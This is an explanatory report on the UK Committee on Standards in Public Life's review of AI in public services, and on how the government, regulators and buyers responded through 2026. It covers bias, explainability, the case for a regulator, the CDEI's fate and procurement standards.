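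The Committee did not think every decision made with AI needed a full explanation. It thought a decision affecting someone's rights or access to a service was more likely to need reasons specific to the case, while a general description might be enough for an administrative tool. It accepted that a regulator might have to keep some details from companies trying to avoid detection. An official who withholds an explanation should have to justify doing so in each case.

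The forecast about neural networks was doubtful even when the Committee made it, because police forces were already using live facial recognition, which typically relies on them. In 2023 the Committee told a House of Lords inquiry that it had gathered its evidence before large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were widely used, and that this evidence "may no longer be comprehensive". The Committee still thought its principles were relevant. By then, some teams at the Ministry of Defence had permission to use public language models for specific tasks.

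Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any output, but the reason may not describe how the model reached it. This matters more when a model scores or ranks people than when it drafts a document that an official can check against the sources, as the Public Sector Fraud Authority's tool does. The Committee's advice to prefer a simple model is still good for a decision based on a few columns of data, but it is much less help to an official whose department has bought a general-purpose chatbot.

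The legal position on explanations was also unclear. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not legally binding. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute argued that the binding articles implied such a right, and the Committee was satisfied with that. The 2025 Act refers to "information about decisions" instead of explanations. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), nonetheless tells councils that they must clearly explain the logic and consequences of automated decisions, and suggests that this may limit how widely they use their new freedom.

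### How bias gets in, and why it is hard to remove

Because machine learning relies on past data, it can reproduce past discrimination. The Committee gave the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014, which learned from earlier hiring to favour men. Bias can also arise without prejudice. For example, a tool for diagnosing skin cancer that has learned only from images of white skin will be less accurate for people with other skin colours.

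Deleting race or sex from the data often fails to remove bias because other variables act as proxies that carry much of the same information, as postcode can for ethnicity. Marion Oswald, a legal academic, looked at a draft West Midlands Police tool that used the number of times officers had stopped and searched someone, and worried about what that number might be a proxy for. Some proxies are harder to spot. The Committee imagined software that treats a defensive tone in a police interview as a sign of future offending, when the suspect may be reacting to an officer who questions ethnic minorities more aggressively.

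Deleting a characteristic can even make a system less fair. Suppose a group of offenders has equal numbers of men and women, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women reoffend. A model with no data on sex, or any proxy for it, will estimate everyone's risk at 30%. That is too high for the women, who may then be treated more harshly than their record justifies. The CDEI had made this argument about reoffending tools.

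Experts told the Committee that AI should not be judged against an imaginary neutral official, because human decisions are biased too, AI can reveal discrimination that nobody had measured, and a well-designed system might be more objective than people. Some cited a study that found judges gave harsher decisions just before lunch. The example is weak because, as critics have pointed out, the order of the cases was not random.

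The comparison with people is reasonable, but scale matters as well as the average amount of bias. A biased tool can affect every case in the country, whereas a prejudiced official affects only their own caseload. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO warns that automated errors can spread quickly and that patterns in a large group may not hold for an individual. A system exposes discrimination only if someone compares its results across groups and acts on them.

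### Durham's risk tool and the equality duty

The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including age, sex, race and disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination means applying to everyone a rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

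Durham Constabulary began using its Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to classify people by their risk of future offending. It used data including age, gender and postcode. A custody officer then considered the result when deciding whether someone could join a programme that kept them out of court. The Committee reprinted an analysis by Robin Allen and Dee Masters, two discrimination lawyers, who saw several possible claims:

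| Data used | Possible claim |
|---|---|
| Age | Direct age discrimination, if people in some age groups score worse |
| Gender | Direct sex discrimination, if men score worse than comparable women |
| Postcode | Indirect race discrimination, or possibly direct, if postcode stands in for race |

The Equality Act allows direct age discrimination to be justified, so Allen and Masters were not quite right that the police could defend only the indirect race claim in this way. There is generally no such defence for direct sex discrimination. The CDEI's argument supports including sex so that the tool does not overstate women's risk, but a man who scores worse because of his sex may then have a direct discrimination claim. The problem remains if a custody officer makes the final decision but relies on the score.

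Contributors told the Committee that the best existing tool against data bias was the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider equality when they make decisions and design services. However, they were unsure how the duty applied to automated decisions. In recommendation 3, the Committee therefore asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act 2010, to write guidance with the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

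The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport reported in 2021 that the three bodies had held initial meetings in February 2020, but that the work had then gone on hold. The EHRC published its guidance on AI in public services in 2022. The guidance is one of the clearest signs of the review's influence, because the department said that the EHRC was developing it "in light of the request" from the Committee. However, the department described guidance on the equality duty, whereas the Committee had asked for guidance on complying with the whole Act, including the rules on direct discrimination that make Durham's use of gender difficult.

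### South Wales Police and the visa tool

The Committee's review noted that in September 2019 the High Court found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition lawful. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 11 August 2020, about six months after the review was published, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. It held that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient.

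The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty (PSED) because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court said that this did not relieve the force of its duty, and that having an officer check each match was not enough to meet it. The judgment strongly supports the contributors who favoured the equality duty, and it gave public bodies a legal reason to test for bias before anyone could prove harm.

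The Committee cited a *Financial Times* report that the Home Office was using an algorithm to sort visa applications, and warned that the algorithm could repeat past discrimination against certain countries. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology, challenged the tool in court, arguing that it used nationality to mark people as higher risk. The Home Office stopped using it in August 2020, before the hearing, and promised to redesign the process, but did not accept the campaigners' allegations. The case is evidence that a legal challenge can end the use of a system, but no court decided whether this one was lawful.

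Both challenges depended on people finding out about a system and having the means to sue. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) argues that government secrecy has long been difficult to challenge, and that this is especially harmful when decisions are automated. In September 2025, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a project on automated decisions in the public sector. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the Commission thinks judicial review may be unsuited to examining these decisions.

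### What front-line providers said they were doing

Recommendations 9 to 15 were meant to catch such problems before they reached a court. Under them, providers should, among other things, review a system's risks after every substantial change to its design and always tell people how to appeal.

The Committee's recommendations were sometimes weaker than its reasoning. It said that public bodies should periodically retest their models on different groups, but in recommendation 12 it asked only that they check that systems "operate as intended", which a system can do and still discriminate. It also said that public bodies should act on the advice of independent oversight bodies such as ethics committees, but in recommendation 13 it asked only for mechanisms that allow proper scrutiny.

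The government did not answer these seven recommendations in 2021, so the best evidence on them is the Committee's 2023 survey. The Committee wrote to 31 organisations, and 13 replied. In his covering letter, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Report Follow Up* (2023), Evans had asked organisations that were not using AI in decisions to send a nil return, so the other 18 cannot be assumed to be non-users. These examples come from the Committee's 2024 update, which summarised the replies.

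| Recommendation | What some organisations reported |
|---|---|
| 9. Risks at the design stage | The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had added fairness, human review and explainability to its data protection assessment |
| 10. Diversity and bias | The Ministry of Defence would check training data for bias; the Ministry of Justice held panels on new algorithms |
| 11. Responsibility | The Department for Transport made a project lead responsible for each system |
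| 12. Monitoring | DWP tested its models for bias and accuracy |
| 13. Oversight | The Ministry of Defence had an ethics advisory panel |
| 14. Appeals | HM Revenue and Customs kept a human in the loop for compliance cases |
| 15. Training | DWP was planning a data literacy programme |

Most of the organisations that replied were at an early stage with AI, and many of their answers were about plans. The answers on appeals were the weakest. In the Committee's summary, no organisation describes telling people that AI had contributed to a decision and how to appeal against it. The 2025 Act only partly fills this gap, because its safeguards cover solely automated decisions, while recommendation 14 also covers "AI-assisted" ones. If software flags a claim and an official then refuses it, the claimant may still have an ordinary right of appeal but may never learn that software was involved.

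Later evidence casts doubt on one of these answers, DWP's account of rigorous testing for bias. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported on an internal DWP fairness analysis from that February, released to the Public Law Project under the Freedom of Information Act. The analysis covered a machine learning tool that looks for possible fraud in claims for universal credit advances, and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups. DWP had not yet analysed the tool for bias by race, sex or religion. It pointed out that a person always made the final decision on payment. This gives some protection against a wrongful refusal, but people whom the tool wrongly selects still bear the burden of an investigation.

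Police facial recognition is a second case. In December 2025 the Home Office published National Physical Laboratory tests of the software that searches images on the Police National Database. At one of the lower settings, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Court of Appeal had found this kind of check missing in South Wales, but the results came years after officers began using the database to search for faces.

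## Advice to regulators, ethical guidance and the buying of AI

Healthcare practitioners told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that they were confident they could introduce AI ethically. Medicine already had clinical trials, clear standards for research and reporting, and a professional system for testing and challenging new practices, and they expected AI to fit within these arrangements. Policing, by contrast, had no clear process for evaluating, buying or deploying facial recognition or software that predicts crime, so each force devised its own safeguards, with mixed results.

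The practitioners were judging their own field, and clinical trials do not cover every use of AI in hospitals. Software that prioritises patients for appointments, for example, may never go through one. The Committee thought policing much more typical of the public sector than medicine. Schools, social care and welfare services might also adopt AI without properly understanding its benefits, its risks or its effect on citizens. The Committee concluded that the existing rules, even taken together, were "not yet fit for purpose", and it had to decide who should improve them.

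### Whether to create an AI regulator

Emma Carmel, a social policy academic at the University of Bath, suggested that a body like the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, could license AI technology and lead on standards and review. In a 2019 lecture, Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called for an independent regulator of algorithms, staffed by technical experts, lawyers and ethicists. He thought the problems were too large and impenetrable for the courts and government to handle without expert help, and that government lacked the technical capacity to do the job itself.

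Most contributors thought a single AI regulator was impractical, and the Committee agreed. The risks depend heavily on the setting, so any review would have to work sector by sector, and a new regulator would inevitably overlap with existing ones. Helen Margetts, of the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, said existing regulators had a lot of expertise because they were already dealing with AI in their markets.

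The argument that a new AI regulator would overlap with existing ones is strong where a capable regulator exists. The comparison with the fertility regulator also has limits, because that authority oversees a narrow set of activities, while a cancer scanner and a benefits fraud detector share little beyond some of the mathematics. But the overlap argument is weakest in the areas that worried the Committee most. The Committee had just said that policing lacked an established framework, so a new regulator would have little to duplicate there. The Department for Work and Pensions has no sector regulator comparable to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care in England. Data protection and equality law apply to the department, but nobody has the job of approving its software in advance.

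### The adviser the Committee wanted

In recommendation 4, the Committee advised against an AI regulator and asked every existing regulator to respond to AI in its own field. It doubted they could do this without help, so it also recommended a "regulatory assurance body", which would identify gaps in regulation and advise regulators and government, but not regulate. This body would need to be fully independent of government so that it could advise without political interference.

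The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the obvious candidate to advise regulators. The government set up the centre in 2018 and said in November that year that it intended the CDEI to look for gaps in regulation and to be established in law. By 2020 this legislation had not been passed, and the Committee found the centre's specific functions unclear. It asked the government to clarify the CDEI's purpose quickly and then legislate. This mattered because a minister can rename, merge or close a unit inside a department, but abolishing a statutory body usually requires Parliament's approval.

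In its 2021 response, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said that the government had consulted in late 2020 on the CDEI's future functions and on whether statutory status would help. The proposed functions were monitoring AI, working with partner organisations and testing possible interventions, none of which quite matched the role the Committee had described. The department added that ministers would receive advice on the matter "in April 2021", but the response did not reach Parliament until 19 May, after that date had passed.

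The department pointed to groups of regulators as a way to find gaps in regulation. The Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom had formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. A larger working group brought together 32 regulators and other organisations, and a sub-group chaired by the ICO would look for gaps and training needs. Such groups let regulators share knowledge at little expense. But the forum focused mainly on digital markets, and a group of regulators may not be the first to notice a problem outside all its members' remits.

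### What became of the CDEI

In February 2024 the government announced that the CDEI had been renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Its main role was to develop tools and techniques to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. It still gave regulators some support, including work with the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission on a competition to find new ways of tackling bias, but DSIT told the Committee that the regulatory assurance role now sat with "other central functions".

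These functions covered much of what the Committee had asked for. The government had issued guidance to help regulators apply its AI principles, set up a team to monitor risks and announced £10 million to improve regulators' capabilities. It also promised a steering committee that would include key regulators, and a review of gaps in their powers. But the functions lacked independence. A team inside a department can't easily say in public that the law is inadequate when the minister disagrees, though it can tell the minister privately.

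DSIT described its approach as aligned with recommendation 4, but it quoted only the part about relying on existing regulators instead of creating a new one. In its 2024 update, the Committee said the government's approach also matched the rest of the recommendation, by giving regulators access to advice from a regulatory assurance body. The government did follow the advice against creating an AI regulator, which required it to do nothing new. But it took on the advisory work without setting up the independent adviser, and it never gave the CDEI a statutory basis.

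The change of name also revived an objection Carmel had raised in 2020, that the Office for AI had a conflict of interest because it both promoted the AI industry and shared responsibility for ethical guidance. The Committee called the concern valid but thought the office had shown a clear commitment to ethics. One organisation can do both jobs conscientiously, but a regulator worried about a product may reasonably want advice from someone whose main task is something other than encouraging adoption.

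The renamed unit lasted less than a year. In January 2025 DSIT divided the unit's work among three teams, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The Government Digital Service took over work on responsible AI in the public sector, including algorithmic transparency. The AI Opportunities Unit took over AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that systems are trustworthy, and the Digital Inclusion team took over research on public attitudes. Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, later told Parliament that the CDEI's remit had not changed with its name but that its functions had "evolved". His answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

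In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT. According to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy, public sector adoption and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office. The Government Digital Service moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and a new AI Taskforce would work at the centre of government. The fact sheet does not name a new department for DSIT's work with regulators. The Institute for Government criticised the reorganisation for splitting the AI minister's responsibilities between two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service.

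### What the regulators reported

When the Committee wrote to regulators in November 2020, most were at an early stage of thinking about AI, and some worried about their limited money and expertise. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, gave a typical reply at the start of its *AI survey responses updated*. It referred to its 2019 document on future risks, which treated AI as one of several innovative technologies affecting legal services.

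In July 2023 the Committee asked 49 regulators for an update, and 25 replied. Almost all were reviewing or adapting their practices. The Food Standards Agency, the Office of Rail and Road, and the Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority had made no changes. The replies probably make regulators as a whole look better prepared than they were, because nearly half did not respond and those with little to report had less reason to. "Adapting" also ranged from setting up in-house data science teams to thinking about the subject.

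Most regulators relied on general principles that apply to any technology. Almost all used what the Committee called "soft powers", such as codes of conduct and guidance, and only a handful could audit or punish organisations.

| Regulator | What it told the Committee in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Care Quality Commission | It could require a doctor to review diagnostic images after AI had given a first view. It wanted a central advisory group for regulators and the health sector. |
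| Nursing and Midwifery Council | Its code expected nurses and midwives to have the digital skills for safe practice. It wanted a pooled team of AI experts. |
| Advertising Standards Authority | It would ban misleading or harmful adverts made with AI under its usual rules. |
| Office of Rail and Road | It had made no changes, partly because it lacked in-house skills and contacts in government. |
| Food Standards Agency | It had made no changes and found the available guidance "crowded, inconsistent". |
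| Office for Statistics Regulation | It said a regulatory assurance body would help it regulate AI in statistics. |

Regulators got most of their advice from one another and found the forums useful, but several expected to need more support because AI was developing faster than the law. The requests for central help are the best evidence for the adviser the Committee recommended three years earlier. Two of these requests came from healthcare regulators, so even regulators in the sector with the strongest existing system wanted more expertise.

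### AI legislation in 2026

The government has not created an AI regulator or passed a general AI law. In July 2024 it promised requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as Edwards and Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The May 2026 King's Speech, which set out the government's next programme of laws, contained no AI bill, according to DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026).

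Two bills in that programme affect the Committee's concerns more directly than a law on powerful models would. The Police Reform Bill would create a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, which contributors to the review had found lacking. The Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen regulators' duty to promote economic growth and let them relax rules temporarily so that companies can test AI, as Figueiredo (2026) reported for the news service MLex. Supervised tests could give regulators the experience that many lacked in 2023, but a stronger growth duty could make them slower to object to a product that the government wants to succeed.

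Ministers have said different things about going further. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would explore AI measures through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Later that month, Smith's comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that the government had tabled a clause that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems.

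On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate the most advanced AI. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported that he told the BBC Britain could lose access to the best models, and that he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. The same article reported that officials also feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

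In 2020 the Committee accepted that existing regulators would do the work better than a new one. The 2026 objection to a new regulator is about Britain's bargaining position with foreign companies, and it would apply even if no existing regulator could do the work. It has little bearing on public services, because a council could follow strict rules on software for housing applications without giving an American developer any reason to withhold its newest model from Britain.

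### Three sets of principles and a long guide

Regulators were not the only ones who found the guidance confusing. In 2020 British government bodies endorsed three sets of ethical principles for AI:

- The Alan Turing Institute's FAST and SUM principles, in the government's guide to using AI. FAST stands for fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency, and SUM covers the values a team should consider before starting a project.
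- The principles of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries.
- The government's own Data Ethics Framework.

The Committee heard warnings about "ethics-shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles best justify what it already does. Recommendation 1 asked the government to endorse and promote a clear set of high-level principles and to explain the purpose and standing of each existing set. The Committee favoured the FAST principles but wanted them described more briefly and clearly. It also asked for an easier guide, because the section on ethics and safety ran to nearly 100 pages and assumed more technical knowledge than the head of a school, council or police force was likely to have. The Committee thought that section would work better as a source for guidance written for each sector, and praised the health department's code of conduct as a model.

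The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport agreed in 2021 that the number of principles could cause confusion. It explained that some set international norms while others guided procurement or daily work in government, and it published a web page listing the main resources. This partly met the request to explain what each set was for. But officials cannot learn from a list which document to follow when two differ, and the department's response added another document, a joint international statement on human rights.

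In 2023 the government proposed five more principles for regulators to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge decisions. In February 2025 the Government Digital Service published the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, a general guide for officials with another ten principles. These are more practical than the earlier ones, and include keeping meaningful human control and involving commercial staff from the start. Officials can now start with one general guide, which is an improvement. But they must use it alongside their own organisation's policies, so the Committee's hope for a single authoritative set of principles remains largely unmet.

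### Putting standards into contracts

A council with no AI specialists has its best chance of getting a system it can explain if it asks for one before signing the contract. But public sector buyers rarely asked for explanations. Officials and suppliers told the Committee that tenders and contracts did not usually mention ethics, and that people tended to consider it midway through development, if at all. Ian O'Gara, of the consultancy Accenture, said ethical standards were "definitely not part of the procurement process".

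Recommendation 5 was that government should use its purchasing power to change this. Buyers would state their ethical requirements early, weigh them when comparing bids and write them into the contract. For example, a council buying software to rank housing applications could require it to produce reasons that officials can pass on to applicants, and give more marks to the bidders that do this best. Marion Oswald also wanted contracts to give public bodies access to a tool's workings as standard. Her proposal included source code escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the code and releases it in agreed circumstances. Rights like these might have helped South Wales Police, whose supplier kept details of its facial recognition training data confidential.

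Contracts can bind a supplier without any new law, and a company that wants the business has a reason to comply. But a small council may have little bargaining power over a large technology company, and detailed requirements can favour suppliers that can afford the paperwork. Central purchasing can help with both problems because the government can negotiate once for many buyers.

About a quarter of public sector technology purchases of common goods and services went through the Digital Marketplace, run by the Crown Commercial Service (CCS), the government's central purchasing body. To advertise there, a company only had to complete a tick-box questionnaire that did not mention ethical standards. The Committee suggested sorting products by features such as explainability and pointed to Canada, which kept a register of responsible AI companies. In recommendation 6, it asked that CCS's planned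 AI purchasing framework include practical tools to help buyers find products that met their ethical requirements.

### What buyers got

The government published guidelines for AI procurement in June 2020. They advise buyers to consider whether a supplier has dealt with data bias, to use diverse teams and to carry out both equality and data protection assessments. This is close to what the Committee wanted, but the Office for AI and the World Economic Forum had published a draft in September 2019, before the review came out. The guidelines are also only advisory, whereas the Committee had asked for requirements.

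CCS then launched a dynamic purchasing system for AI, an electronic list that suppliers can join at any time and from which public bodies invite bids. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport dated the launch to September 2020, while CCS gave December. Suppliers had to meet a baseline ethical standard to join. This was a clear improvement on the tick-box form, but a minimum standard only keeps out the worst suppliers and does not help a buyer work out which approved product gives the best explanations.

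CCS sent the Committee an update letter in November 2023, which was published with DSIT's reply. The letter included the statement that more could be done to help public bodies find AI products that met their ethical requirements, "which has not been done". That sentence begins "we said in our report", so CCS may have copied it from a Committee draft, but CCS's chief executive signed the letter without disputing the point. CCS promised guidance for buyers and a review of its contract terms. The Committee's 2024 update mentioned the purchasing system and its baseline standard but left out the statement that the tools were still missing.

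In February 2024 DSIT announced plans for a stronger measure, a scheme called AI Management Essentials that would set a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI. It promised to consult on making the scheme compulsory for public sector suppliers. In November 2024 it opened a consultation on a draft, a self-assessment questionnaire aimed mainly at smaller companies. The draft covered how a company manages AI, such as whether it keeps records and assesses risks, but did not evaluate individual products, so a company could do well on it while selling a system that its buyers could not explain.

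The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, also changed general procurement law. It requires public buyers to have regard to the importance of public benefit and integrity as well as value for money, and to award contracts to the "most advantageous" tender, which need not be the cheapest. Award criteria must relate to the subject of the contract. A council can therefore give marks for explanations or bias testing in the software, but would find it harder to do what the Committee wanted and reward a company for its general ethical culture. The Act contains no specific ethical requirements for AI, so a contract can be lawful even if the buyer never asked for explanations.
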